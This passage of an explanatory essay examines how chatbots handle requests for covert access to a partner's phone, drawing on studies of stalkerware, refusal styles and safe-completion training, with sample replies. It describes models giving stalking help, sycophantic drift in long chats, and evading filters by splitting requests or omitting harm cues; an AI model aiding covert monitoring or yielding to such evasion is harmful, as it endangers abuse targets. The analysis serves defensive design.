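The experiment also did not test harmless requests for comparison. A system that refused every request after reading about violence against women would have scored 100%, even if it also refused to help a survivor write to her sister about being tracked by her husband. An abuser won't add the preamble himself, so a company would have to include it in the system's standing instructions. Before doing so, the company would need to know how many legitimate requests the preamble blocked.

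McGlynn and colleagues say tests have shown that chatbots give the same help with stalking when users present the request as curiosity or affection as when they state a harmful purpose. This seems to conflict with the Lyu study, in which a statement about harm changed nearly everything. The two findings could both be true of different systems. Grok answered Harrison Dupré whether or not she mentioned stalking, so disguising the request would have made no difference. But if a system refuses requests that contain a clear sign of harm, leaving out that sign could be enough to get its help.

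### Longer conversations

Nearly all of this evidence comes from single messages. But Harrison Dupré continued some of her conversations with Grok, and its plan for running into the classmate became more specific as she gave it details such as the name of the university.

McGlynn and colleagues explain why misuse is hard to detect in long conversations. Many filters check one message at a time, and someone who wants help with stalking can split the request into messages that each look harmless. Detecting the full request would require a system that checks the whole conversation.

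A man might start by asking how to cope with jealousy and mention only much later that he knows his girlfriend's passcode. An assistant that kept track of the conversation would by then know much more about his purpose than any of the single prompts in these tests revealed. But it would also have spent an hour being sympathetic to him, and McGlynn and colleagues argue that models trained for user satisfaction tend to go along with whatever story a user has begun. A test that stops after one reply can't show whether the extra information or the tendency to go along would matter more.

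## How should an assistant handle a request whose purpose it cannot verify?

In a research interview, a survivor of abuse asked, "If you uninstall an app, does it still have access to your data?" Prakash and colleagues included the question in their test of chatbots. A man who had put an app on his girlfriend's phone might ask the same question after she deleted the app, to find out whether he would still receive her messages. An assistant given only the question can't tell who asked it, so it has to choose one reply for everyone who might ask.

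That choice is fairly easy because a truthful answer reassures or warns the survivor and gives the man almost nothing he can use. The choice is much harder when someone asks how to get into a phone without the passcode.

### Who might be asking, and what they need

A survivor may want to find out whether someone is monitoring her phone, and how to stop it without provoking her abuser. Specialist clinics help with this, but Prakash and colleagues knew of only three in the United States, in New York, Seattle and Madison. A survivor who lives elsewhere, or whose partner checks where she goes, may have no better source of help than an assistant.

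**An owner who has forgotten a passcode** has a strong claim to get back in and usually has an official way to do it. Phone makers and account providers run recovery processes and can ask for proof of purchase or identity, which an assistant in a chat cannot reliably check. But recovery often means erasing the phone, so an owner without a backup can lose years of photos.

A parent may want to limit what a child can install, spend or see, and to know where the child is. The parental controls that come with most phones do this well for an eight-year-old, but they generally don't show a parent everything a teenager writes to her friends.

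**A bereaved relative** may want a son's last photos, or messages that help explain how he died. Large account providers accept requests from relatives, and some let people choose in advance who will receive their data. Requests can be slow, and the law sometimes bars providers from releasing messages, but a provider can confirm the death by asking for a death certificate.

An employer may need to recover a work phone from a former employee or investigate a leak. A written policy and management software installed before the employee gets the phone are enough in nearly all such cases. An employer who asks a chatbot how to get into one employee's phone probably has neither.

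A forensic examiner works under a warrant or with signed consent and has specialist tools and vendors, so a refusal from a general chatbot does her little harm. Her laboratory might also use an assistant that a developer has set up for such work. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude to take this kind of setting into account. Its example is a request for medical information, which Claude should answer more readily if the developer's instructions describe the users as skilled professionals than if they tell it to treat everyone as an anonymous member of the public. The developer can check who its customers are, so its description of them deserves more trust than a user's own claim.

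**Someone who suspects an affair**, like the man in the kitchen, also has real interests. He may be deciding whether to marry his girlfriend or worrying about an infection. No official route will give him her messages, because only she can agree to share them. He has other options, though none offers the certainty he hopes to find on her phone. He can ask her, get tested, or leave without proof. If he were married and divorcing, a lawyer could seek relevant evidence through the court.

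**An abuser** may be that same man. He has no legitimate need for access, though he may badly need help with his own behaviour.

A person can also belong to more than one of these groups. A survivor may want to read her violent husband's phone to find out whether he is tracking her. Her need is serious, but she is still asking for covert access.

### What people say about their reasons

Bellini and colleagues (2020), in *So-called privacy breeds evil*, studied people who had monitored a partner or were considering it, whereas most research on partner surveillance relies on survivors. They analysed 556 stories from public infidelity forums, in which people boasted about what they had done, advised others on avoiding detection and asked what to do next.

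University of Lausanne's *Interdependent Privacy and Surveillance in Intimate Relationships*, a summary of the study, lists four justifications:

- making sure that a partner was faithful
- gathering evidence of a betrayal
- understanding a sudden change in behaviour
- controlling a partner's devices or social media accounts

The first three can sound reasonable, and many of the people who gave them were probably sincere. Input's *Americans are obsessed with digitally stalking their loved ones* quotes a husband who wanted to get past his wife's password. He wrote that she had become more sociable with her colleagues and had lied about money and about who she went drinking with. All of this may have been true, but it explains only why he wanted to read her messages. It doesn't show that she had agreed to it, and if anything suggests that she hadn't.

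Someone who says "I need to know whether she's cheating" is usually telling the truth about his purpose, which is covert access. An assistant that fully believes him still has no reason to help. Lying is therefore not the main danger, though people often discuss stated motives as if it were.

A detailed story is also easy to produce. Tseng and colleagues found that many forum users who asked how to read a partner's messages included a long account of their situation, often admitting that they had already read some. According to the Lausanne summary, established members sometimes told newcomers to share their story before asking for answers. An assistant that helped only people with sympathetic stories would likewise encourage users to tell them, and a user who couldn't think of one could get another chatbot to write it.

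Bellini and colleagues also describe four stages in how people's attitudes change. Someone starts with expectations of a partner, becomes suspicious when the partner seems to fall short, and then either escalates the surveillance or cuts it back. Only some of those who stop reflect on what they did. One man quoted by Input wrote that he was "fighting the urge" to go through his girlfriend's phone at night, after doing it every night for a while. He might ask an assistant for help with jealousy one day and for spyware another, with much the same motive, and the assistant should refuse only the request for spyware.

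Forum posts are limited evidence because nobody checked the stories and people who post on infidelity forums expect sympathetic readers. These posters may also differ from people who ask a chatbot in private.

Claims to be a victim are harder to set aside, because an assistant should take them seriously. Bellini (2024), in *Abusive Partner Perspectives on Technology Abuse*, pooled seven studies of 152 people in programmes for abusive partners. These participants described being targets of technology abuse far more often than they admitted deliberately using it against a partner. One man said that his ex had cloned his phone and knew where he was every day. Bellini could not check this, and some of these accounts may well have been true.

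The staff who ran the programmes couldn't reliably check such claims either, even though a typical programme lasted about 29 weeks and they sometimes heard the survivor's side through a separate support worker. When they did, they couldn't always confront the man with it, since he might have punished her for telling. An assistant that has only one paragraph from one side is much less able to judge who is telling the truth.

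### Which signals are worth anything?

Anyone can say, "It's my phone," and even a user who is telling the truth may have paid for a phone that his girlfriend uses. An assistant can still offer help that is useful only if the claim is honest. For example, it can direct him to the manufacturer's recovery process, where the manufacturer can ask for proof.

A man who wants access to his partner's phone can easily say that she knows about it, even if she doesn't. If she does know, she can unlock the phone herself or sit beside him while they set up location sharing. Requiring her to take part adds little inconvenience for an honest couple, but it makes the help nearly useless to a man who is lying about her agreement.

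A request for concealment is much better evidence of purpose, because a user who wants help with concealment has to ask for it. Suppose the man in the kitchen realises that "without her noticing" sounds bad and leaves it out. He may get an answer, but it won't tell him how to avoid being noticed, which is the part of the help he most wanted.

Survivors of abuse also need secrecy, so the assistant has to consider who the user wants to hide something from. A woman who asks how to check her own phone without her husband finding out is hiding the check from someone who may be monitoring her, whereas a man who asks how to read someone else's messages secretly is hiding the access from the person whose messages he would read. Some requests remain unclear even then. Someone who asks how to hide an app on "my phone" may want to protect a safety app, or may plan to hide an app on someone else's phone.

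It also matters whether the information helps people detect monitoring or carry it out. Prakash and colleagues found a Reddit post from someone whose ex-husband had put monitoring software on her devices, asking how to find and remove it. Instructions for doing so give her roughly what she needs, whoever else reads them. An abuser could use the same instructions to learn what a check would reveal, but an assistant can reduce that risk by explaining how to look for monitoring without explaining how to evade the search.

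Concealment and detection are more useful criteria than ownership or knowledge because the assistant can judge them from what its reply would let someone do, without finding out anything about the user.

An account's history can reveal a pattern, but it can mislead when a couple shares a login. If a man has asked about spyware and his wife later uses the same account to ask whether her phone is safe, the assistant could mistake her for him. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* asks models to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October 2026 update also added guidance on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend.

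An assistant can infer very little about a user's purpose from an angry tone. *How digital devices can become weapons in our relationships*, an article in the University of Melbourne's magazine *Pursuit*, describes a study in which 35 people who had used technology harmfully in relationships wrote stories about characters in everyday situations. Anger was the emotion that most often led those characters to act. But a woman who has just found a tracker in her car is also likely to be angry.

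### Why "she is my wife" does not establish consent

A wife is an adult who can give or refuse permission, and a user who says "she is my wife" hasn't said which she did. Married people are more likely to share some things, but people who share a passcode often still object to a secret search, and the statutes on unauthorised access make no exception for husbands.

An assistant can still infer from the sentence that another adult uses the phone, that the user probably lives with her, and that he can probably pick it up while she is asleep. This makes access easier and discovery more dangerous for her, so the assistant should be more careful. Lyu and colleagues found that Claude and ChatGPT tended to be less careful when a prompt named a partner.

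"She gave me permission last year" is a little better, because it is at least a claim about consent. But permission can be narrow and can end. If the man also wants to keep her from noticing, he has contradicted himself, since he wouldn't need to hide a search she had agreed to.

### Counting everyone who sends the same message

Since an assistant often can't tell senders apart, it can weigh a reply's expected benefit and harm across everyone who sends the same message. Suppose a share *p* of them intend covert access. Let *B* be the average benefit to each of the others of getting the requested help rather than the next best alternative. Let *H* be the average harm to a target when covert access succeeds, and let uplift be the extra chance of success that the reply provides. The expected benefit per sender is then (1 − *p*)*B*, and the expected harm is *p* × uplift × *H*.

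The requested help does more good than harm when *p* is below the break-even share, *B* / (*B* + uplift × *H*). Every number in this table is invented, and the points are useful only for comparison.

| Request | *p* | *B* | Uplift | *H* | Benefit per 1,000 people | Harm per 1,000 people | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a partner's messages secretly | 95% | 2 | 10% | 100 | 100 | 9,500 | 17% |
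| Check one's own phone for monitoring | 5% | 20 | 2% | 100 | 19,000 | 100 | 91% |
| Get past a forgotten passcode, with no official route | 20% | 10 | 10% | 100 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Get past a forgotten passcode, with an official route | 20% | 1 | 10% | 100 | 800 | 2,000 | 9% |

In the first row, the 50 people who don't intend covert access might be novelists or just curious. The assistant could be badly wrong about *p* and still be right to refuse, because even if only half of the 1,000 people intended covert access, helping would do 5,000 points of harm and 1,000 points of good. In the second row, helping would likewise be right even if most of the senders were abusers.

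An official way to regain access changes whether an assistant should help with a forgotten passcode, even though the intentions of the people asking stay the same. If the manufacturer can let most owners back in, instructions for getting past the lock help them only slightly more than directions to the manufacturer. *B* falls from 10 to 1, and the instructions do more harm than good. If the official route fails many owners, *B* should be higher, and there is again a case for giving the instructions.

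Uncertainty about *p* also matters when there is an official route. Suppose the true share could be 5% or 30%. The instructions would do more good than harm at 5% (950 points against 500) but more harm than good at 30% (700 against 3,000). Benefit and harm both change linearly with *p*, so an assistant that thinks the two values are equally likely can use their average, 17.5%. The benefit is then 825 points and the harm 1,750, so it should withhold the instructions and point people to the official route. Without that route, both values are below the break-even share of 50%, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision.

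*H* is at least as uncertain, because it averages cases as different as a girlfriend who never finds out and a woman whose former partner finds her new address. If one successful access in 1,000 led to a killing, and a killing counted as 100,000 points, those killings alone would add 100 points to *H*, doubling it. Anthropic's constitution applies similar reasoning to much larger harms. It says Claude should withhold serious help with bioweapons even from someone who is probably doing vaccine research, because the risk of helping a malicious person is too high.

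The assistant's own policy can also raise the share *p*. Suppose it explains how to get past a lock to anyone who writes "it's my own phone", and there is no official route. At first, 800 owners and 200 people with bad intentions use the phrase. If word spreads and 600 more people with bad intentions use it, the harm equals the benefit, although nothing has changed for the owners. A claim that anyone can make therefore tends to become less reliable once people know that it works.

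### Honest people, parents and misjudged victims

An honest person can fairly object to this reasoning. A widow who wants her husband's last photos has done nothing wrong, but an assistant that bases its answer on everyone who might send the same request treats her as if she might have. This harms her, though less when the official route works, when the assistant withholds only the risky part of the answer, and when the reply doesn't accuse her of anything. Anthropic's list of faults in an overcautious reply includes unnecessarily assuming bad intent and judging a request harmful by its superficial features.

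The hardest honest request to refuse is probably from a survivor who wants to read her violent husband's phone because she thinks he is planning something. She may be right, and the police may not have helped her. But an assistant that helped anyone who told this story would also help some men like those in Bellini's study, who readily described themselves as targets. Reading his phone could also put her in more danger if he caught her. On balance, an assistant should decline to help with covert access and instead help with her safety and the evidence she already has, even though this will sometimes be the wrong answer for the person asking.

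Parents can also object that they have real authority over their children. A mother doesn't need her six-year-old's consent to look at his tablet, and it would be absurd for an assistant to treat her as a stalker. She can set up controls, tell him about them and ask for the tablet, so, unlike a jealous partner, she rarely needs to hide what she is doing. An assistant should help with questions about visible controls, since the answers serve many families and are of little use to someone who wants to monitor an adult in secret.

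Secretly reading a teenager's messages is harder to justify. The National Youth Rights Association, a campaign group, argues in *Parental privacy violations* that living without a right to privacy can drastically harm a child's development, mental health and close friendships. This argument is much stronger for a 16-year-old than for a six-year-old. But even a good parent may want secrecy if he fears that his daughter is suicidal, or that an adult is arranging to meet her, and believes she would delete everything if he asked. An assistant should treat that as an emergency and help him act today, by talking to her, staying with her, or contacting a crisis service or the police. It doesn't need to teach him covert monitoring, which would be slower and could also be used to spy on his wife.

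The assistant also can't verify that a person the user calls a child is one. One man in Bellini's study banned his children from social media because he feared online predators, then extended the ban to his partner. "You gotta protect your family," he explained. If he had asked an assistant how to keep his family safe online, the request might have sounded like ordinary parenting.

Finally, a model may misjudge who the abuser is. For *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) took 475 posts from a Reddit relationship-advice forum, each with one clear victim and one clear perpetrator. They rewrote each post in four versions, one for each combination of male and female victim and perpetrator, and asked four models whether each version described partner violence.

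The GPT model recognised violence in 17.1% of the versions with a male victim and a male perpetrator, 12.2% of those with a male victim and a female perpetrator, and 16.2% of those with a female victim and a male perpetrator. The stories were otherwise the same, so the genders account for the difference. All four models recognised violence against a man less often when the perpetrator was a woman. When the victim was a woman, Gemini 3 and Llama 4 recognised violence more often if the perpetrator was also a woman, while Grok 3 and the GPT model recognised it less often. The paper calls a female perpetrator a consistent negative predictor of abuse recognition, which fits its results for male victims better than its results for female victims.

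The models also differed in what they counted as abuse. Gemini 3 labelled 17% to 19% of the versions as technology-facilitated abuse, compared with about 2% for Grok 3. Prama and colleagues had no expert judgements for comparison, so the study can't show which model was more accurate. Gemini's figures for the two same-sex versions are identical on all ten measures, which looks more like a data error than a finding. The narrator was always the victim, so the study didn't test whether a model can recognise an abuser who poses as one.

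This is a good reason not to make help depend on the model's view of the couple. Suppose a man asks how to check whether his wife is reading his messages. If the assistant helps anyone check their own phone, he gets a useful answer even if the model wouldn't have recognised her behaviour as abuse. If it declines to help anyone secretly read an adult partner's messages, it refuses a woman who wants to monitor her husband just as it refuses a man who wants to monitor his wife.

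Such a rule doesn't remove the bias completely. Bias can still affect how seriously the model treats a man's fear and whether it warns him that his wife may react badly if he removes an app. Developers could check for this by sending the same requests with the genders swapped, as Prama and colleagues did, and having people who work with survivors of both sexes read the replies.

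## What should an assistant offer instead?

If an assistant only tells the man in the kitchen "I can't help with that," he still has his suspicion and his girlfriend's passcode. The assistant would do better to say what it won't do, briefly explain why, and then help with the problem behind the request.

When refusing, an assistant should say which act it won't help with. If a man asks how to secretly read a woman's messages, the assistant can answer, "I won't help you read her messages without her knowing," which leaves him free to ask how to talk to her. A broader refusal such as "I can't discuss phone security" would also turn away an abuse survivor who wants to check her own phone. It's also untrue, so the man may reword his request and try again.

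The assistant can usually explain its refusal in one sentence, saying that the messages are private to the user's girlfriend and the people who write to her, and that reading them secretly may be a crime. A long explanation gives him more to argue with, and if the assistant quotes the words that led to the refusal, he learns what to leave out next time.

Helping with the underlying problem is harder, because a user who asks for his partner's messages needs to decide whether he trusts her. A careless alternative can also give him the same access, as when a chatbot suggests a parental control app instead of stalkerware. A simple check is whether the alternative would still work if she knew about it. Talking to her or seeing a counsellor would, but a hidden app wouldn't.

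### Warnings and accusations

If an assistant warns the man that secretly reading messages may be illegal but then explains how to avoid being caught, he can still use the explanation. Partial answers are especially risky in his case because he can already open her phone, and one general sentence about what she might notice could be all he is missing.

Accusing the user is also a mistake. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified how they refused. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, such as harm or illegality, 23% gave no reason, and 6% cited the company's rules. Only 39% supplied a useful alternative, though 55% offered to help with something else. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the rate was between 0% and 4%.

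Li and colleagues argue that citing ethical reasons places the blame on the user. That seems too strong for a sentence like "this may be illegal", which is about the act, but it fits better when the assistant guesses at the user's character. In their examples, a model refused a violent request and then suggested the user might need a mental health professional. That may be reasonable when someone asks how to paralyse a person with a knife, but it would be cruel to a widow who wants her husband's photos. A survivor whose partner keeps telling her she is paranoid might stop asking for help. These effects are plausible, but Li and colleagues studied only the replies, not how people reacted to them.

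### How people react to a refusal

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 people in the United States eight questions each, with a harmless motive to imagine for half of them and a harmful one for the rest. Participants then rated a pre-written reply to each question on measures such as helpfulness, transparency and frustration.

| Type of reply | How participants rated it | Weakness when someone asks for covert access |
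|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | Worst | Gives an honest person nowhere to go |
| Refusal with a reason | Better than a flat refusal, especially on transparency | The reason can turn into a lecture |
| Redirection to safer information | Better than a flat refusal, slightly behind a reason | The alternative may serve the same purpose |
| Vague partial help, with no open refusal | Best of the four refusals | May supply the missing piece, and doesn't tell an honest person that the answer is incomplete |
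| Full answer | Best overall | Supplies the access |

People's dislike of flat refusals is fairly well established. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that earlier user studies also found that people generally prefer explanations and other options to a bare denial.

The popularity of vague partial help is a less useful guide. It hurt people's opinions less than half as much as a flat refusal did, and Zheng and colleagues recommend it when a user's intent is uncertain. But they define it as a reply that appears cooperative while being deliberately vague, so people may have liked it partly because they couldn't tell it was a refusal. A survivor who gets a deliberately incomplete answer about her phone might believe she has finished checking it, whereas after an open refusal she would at least know to look elsewhere.

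Participants in the study preferred a full answer whatever motive they had imagined, so user approval can't be the test of a good reply. A company that trained its assistant on approval alone would be training it to help users with harmful motives. The study tested reasons and redirection separately, so it doesn't show how people would rate a reply that combined them. Participants were also role-playing, and the study didn't measure whether any reply prevented harm.

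### Safe completions

OpenAI has changed its training to encourage more helpful refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method, which the company used for GPT-5. Earlier training taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answer it fully or refuse. The new training evaluates the model's reply instead. The model can answer directly, give only general information within safety limits, or refuse politely with a brief reason and alternatives.

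During training, each reply receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. Detailed instructions for secretly reading a girlfriend's messages might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so the reward would be 0, with or without a warning. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that offers good alternatives might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. These scores are invented, but they show why the method favours redirection over a flat refusal.

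The method could also favour a vague answer over the redirection. Such an answer, with a helpfulness score of 0.8 and a safety score of 0.5, would earn 0.4, less than the redirection. But if the grader thought the vagueness made it nearly harmless and raised the safety score to 0.9, it would earn 0.72, more than the redirection. The method therefore depends on the grader recognising that even a vague answer can tell a partner enough to access the phone covertly.

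In the company's tests, human reviewers compared two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their training. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model's replies more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version's in 30%. In automated grading, helpfulness improved most on malicious requests, which the version trained to refuse had mostly answered with bare refusals.

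Yuan and colleagues don't report separate results for covert access to phones, but one of their examples is similar. They class a question about regaining access to an account as dual-use because the answer could also help someone get into another person's account. Their grading scale for helpfulness gives three points out of four for alternatives that advance "the user's stated goal". This could reward the wrong reply to a jealous user, whose stated goal may be to find out whom their girlfriend is texting. The training reward is better designed because it also counts support for the user's underlying well-being. Neither measure of helpfulness includes the girlfriend's interests, so the safety score has to account for them.

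Later research has kept the refusal more visible. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model as it writes so that it still refuses but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. This approach suits requests for covert access better than replacing the refusal with general information on the same topic.

### Do warnings stop people?

A large trial of warning messages on Pornhub in the United Kingdom addressed a much more serious crime, child sexual abuse. The site's operator keeps a list of more than 28,000 banned terms associated with it. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, searching for one of these terms brought up a warning that the behaviour was illegal and a chatbot called reThink, which directed users to Stop It Now, a service that supports people who want to stop.

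*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) found that the reThink chatbot appeared 2.8 million times between March 2022 and August 2023 and led to 1,656 requests for information or services. That is about one request for every 1,700 appearances, though the same person could see it many times. Scanlan's presentation *reThink Chatbot* adds that 490 people visited the Stop It Now website after a warning and that the helpline identified 68 callers who had used the chatbot.

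NWG Network reports that searches for this material fell during the trial and that one warning was enough in 82% of sessions. This doesn't mean the warning stopped 82% of people, since some would have given up after one search anyway and others may have gone to another site. The chatbot's contribution is also uncertain because the warning had already been running for a year when the chatbot was added, according to the *reThink Chatbot Evaluation Report*.

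The results apply only partly to covert access. A list of banned words that caught the man in the kitchen would also catch survivors. He may also think he is in the right, whereas people searching for child abuse material almost certainly know it is illegal. The lesson about timing does apply, since some people will accept help offered at the moment they are looking for something harmful, even if most ignore it. An assistant can also do more than a pop-up because it can respond to the worry he has just described.

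### What chatbots tell survivors

A survivor asking about her own phone should get a full answer, so the quality of the advice matters more than the style of refusal. Prakash and colleagues had experts rate 268 replies to survivors' questions, and 86% fell short on accuracy, completeness or safety. The share of unsafe replies ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee.

The paper's introduction also reports that 81% of replies were ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and that 60% left out critical safety warnings. The paper doesn't explain how these figures relate to the 86%, but they probably count different faults. If the 86% includes every reply with either kind of fault, then about 55% of replies had both kinds and about 5% lacked only the safety warnings.

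The most common safety fault, found 88 times, was failing to warn the user not to alert the abuser. In another 80 cases, the reply didn't mention that making changes could lead him to escalate the abuse. These omissions occurred even though the researchers had told GPT-4o and Claude to prioritise the user's safety. The chatbots also recommended virtual private networks 21 times for problems that these networks don't solve, and five times suggested jamming or faking location signals, although jamming is illegal in the United States.

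The experts marked a reply as incomplete if, for example, it didn't explain that some spyware can survive a factory reset. A reply that met every such requirement could be too long for a frightened person to use. In a separate survey, participants complained 71 times that replies were overwhelming, most often about Ruth, which once wrote 692 words to someone whose spouse was spying on her.

For that survey, Prakash and colleagues screened 1,133 people online without mentioning abuse by a partner. They identified 141 who had experienced such abuse through technology, and 114 of them gave usable answers. Participants read five questions, each with a chatbot's reply, and rated how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow. More than 87% of the confidence ratings for Claude and Aimee were "somewhat confident" or better, compared with 72% for Ruth.

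Aimee therefore received the highest average confidence from survivors and the worst safety rating from experts. Participants also showed no significant preference for replies the experts considered perfect. Only 22 replies met that standard, too few to rule out a real difference, but survivors can't be expected to notice a missing warning. Many did think about danger, though. Fear of escalation came up 72 times, and one participant feared that asking for her own phone plan "could lead to an argument". The participants were judging replies to other people's questions and didn't have to act on them.

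Newer models may do better, but there is little published evidence, especially for 2026 models. In the September 2025 test by Tabassum and colleagues, which included GPT-5, most replies still left out something critical. Our Wave's *Are AI Tools Safe for Survivors* points out that there is also no validated benchmark of AI safety for survivors of sexual violence.

### Before she removes anything

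Removing stalkerware can alert the man who installed it, so a woman who finds it on her phone needs a safety plan before she removes it. The plan should cover how he might react, where she could go and who could help. A trained advocate can work it out with her.

The assistant can next help the user collect evidence, if doing so is safe. Prakash and colleagues suggest keeping the monitored phone or account for this purpose and using a new email account or a second phone for everything private. The person doing the monitoring may see screenshots saved on the monitored phone, so it's safer to photograph the screen with another device.

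She should then change her passwords from a device he has never been able to use, such as a library computer or a phone lent by a specialist clinic. If she changes them on the monitored phone, he may see the new ones. If she moves to a new phone, she can generally copy photos and contacts safely, but restoring apps and their data from a backup can also transfer the stalkerware.

This order won't suit everyone. Leaving the monitoring in place lets him keep reading her messages, and a woman in immediate danger may have to leave without her phone. An assistant should explain the risks of waiting and of acting, and let her decide.

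### The conversation may be visible too

A woman who asks a chatbot for help on a monitored phone may reveal her plans to the person monitoring her. Next Step's *Considerations of Using AI Chatbots* warns that an abuser with access to the phone could read any safety plan in the chat. Even without spyware, he might be able to read it by opening the app. Haupt (2026) reports in *The New Relationship Minefield* that people are reading their partners' AI chat histories and finding painful secrets.

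Chatbot histories can be more revealing than text messages. A woman may tell a chatbot that she is thinking of leaving her partner before she has told anyone else. If the couple share an account and the assistant remembers earlier conversations, it might mention her questions while he is using it. This last risk follows from how shared accounts and memory work, but it isn't a documented case.

Deleting the chat helps only a little. It won't remove what stalkerware has already copied from the screen, and a suddenly empty history may make an abuser suspicious. The company may also keep a copy. In 2025, the court in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted. The National Network to End Domestic Violence objected to the order in *New OpenAI Court Order Raises Serious Concerns About AI Privacy and Safety* (NNEDV, 2025). The court ended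 that general requirement later the same year. Even so, a chatbot doesn't have the strict duty of confidentiality that US law places on domestic violence advocates.

The assistant should therefore mention the risk at the start of its reply rather than at the end of a long answer, so that she sees it before she types out her plans.

### Where to send people

In the United States, the National Domestic Violence Hotline offers help by phone, text and online chat. NNEDV's Safety Net project specialises in technology, and NNEDV's *The Safety Net Survivor's Guide to AI* (2025) covers the risks of using chatbots for support. In Canada, Tech Safety Canada trains anti-violence workers and provides practical guidance. In a presentation of its work, Wong (2026) reported that 95% of Canadian shelter workers had supported someone experiencing this kind of abuse. In England, Refuge runs the national helpline.

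Apple publishes a *Personal Safety User Guide*, and the Safety Check feature on iPhones lets users review which people and apps can see their information. If a woman uses it to stop sharing her location, the other person may notice, so the advice about planning first still applies. Android menus differ between manufacturers, so she will need the guide for her own phone.

An assistant should check contact details before giving them. Nonprofit Quarterly quotes a member of Aimee's team saying that users had reported wrong phone numbers. A link alone may not be enough, because Srirag and colleagues found that much of the material on Australian support sites required the reading level of someone finishing school or starting university. The assistant can put the relevant part in simpler words and include the link so that the user can check it against the original.

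### Four sample replies

The man in the kitchen might get this reply:

> I won't help you read her messages without her knowing. They're private, and looking in secret could be a crime. It's hard to live with this kind of doubt, though, and I can help you work out what to say to her. I'd suggest talking when you're both calm, and stopping if you start getting angry. If you can't believe what she tells you, you can still decide to leave without proof. If you keep wanting to check up on her, a counsellor can help with that.

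The advice about anger matters because the assistant doesn't know whether he is violent. It shouldn't send him to confront her that evening.

A father who wants to read his 14-year-old daughter's messages in secret needs to say what he is afraid of:

> I wouldn't start by reading her messages in secret, and I won't help set that up. What has made you worried? If you think she may hurt herself, or an adult is trying to meet her, I'd stay with her and call emergency services or a crisis line now. If it's less urgent, I'd tell her what you've noticed. I can help you plan that conversation, or choose app and spending limits that she knows about.

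For a mother whose son has died, the reply should be kind and get to the practical help quickly:

> I'm so sorry about your son. I can't help get past the lock on his phone, because I have no way to check whose phone it is. His photos may also be in an online account, and the company that runs it may have a process for relatives to request them. It will probably ask for a death certificate. You could lose what's on the phone if you erase it or keep guessing the passcode. If you tell me which country you're in and who made the phone, I can help you write the request.

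A survivor in the United States who thinks her husband is monitoring her phone should see the most urgent warning first:

> If he can see what's on this phone, he may be able to see this chat, so it would be safer to continue on a device he has never used, if you can. I'd wait to remove apps or change passwords until you've thought about how he might react, because he may notice and you could lose evidence. The National Domestic Violence Hotline can help you plan at 1-800-799-7233. It's best to call from a phone he can't check. If you're in danger now, 911 is the number to call. Is it safe for you to keep talking here?

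This reply leaves out how to look for stalkerware. She will need that information, but she should read it on a safer device. The assistant will use her answer to the last question to decide whether to continue.

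## What can a refusal achieve when the same help is available elsewhere?

The man in the kitchen may not want help talking to his girlfriend. He can paste the same question into another chatbot and may have an answer within a minute. If he does, the first assistant's refusal hasn't protected her.

Plenty of evidence supports this objection. Guides to monitoring a partner are easy to find, and companies sell stalkerware openly. In Harrison Dupré's test, Grok answered questions about stalking that four other chatbots declined. Lyu and colleagues point out that users can switch providers when one refuses, and conclude that the most permissive widely available system sets the level of safety for all of them. Even if every company tightened its rules, people could run open-weight models at home, where no company could close their account. Lyu and colleagues say they excluded open-weight models,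 but one system in their study, Qwen 3 Next 80B, is also free to download, and it almost never refused.

A refusal may also stop the people least likely to do harm. A man who has spent months trying to find his ex-wife will keep looking after a chatbot refuses to help. Someone who was only curious may give up, and so may a widow who wanted the photos on her husband's phone.

Nobody has measured the numbers that determine how much a refusal achieves. Let *s* be the chance that someone gains covert access with the assistant's help, *a* the chance with the best alternative, and *d* the share of people who give up when the assistant refuses. Refusing then lowers the chance of success by *s* − (1 − *d*)*a*. People who think refusals are pointless assume that *d* is close to zero and *a* is almost as high as *s*.

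Suppose 1,000 people ask for help, of whom 50% would succeed with the assistant's help (*s*) and 45% with help from elsewhere (*a*). If nobody gives up, refusing prevents 50 successful attempts. If one person in ten gives up, it prevents 95. These figures are invented, but they show that a little discouragement can matter as much as the difference in quality between two sources of help. Discouragement matters less if the people who give up would have done little harm.

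### Five reasons to refuse

A company might refuse for several reasons, and preventing access is only part of what it might hope to achieve.

| Aim | What would count as success |
|---|---|
| Not taking part in a wrong | The company's product doesn't supply the help |
| Adding delay and effort | Some people give up or reconsider |
| Withholding tailored coaching | The person ends up with advice that fits the situation less well |
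| Refusing to make monitoring seem normal | The person becomes less inclined to see secret monitoring as acceptable |
| Steering the person elsewhere | Some people take up safer help |

An assistant that refuses avoids taking part in a wrong, even if the same help is available elsewhere. A locksmith who won't let a man into his ex-girlfriend's flat has no part in the burglary, even if another locksmith opens the door an hour later. But his refusal does little for the ex-girlfriend, and avoiding involvement can't justify much harm to other people. A company that turned away survivors who ask about stalkerware, so as to avoid any part in abuse, would be harming them for the sake of its principles.

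Delay works better against an impulsive person than a patient one. Jealousy rises and falls, and some people who post on infidelity forums describe fighting the urge to look. But a few minutes' delay may change nothing for someone who already has the passcode and can get to the phone again the next night.

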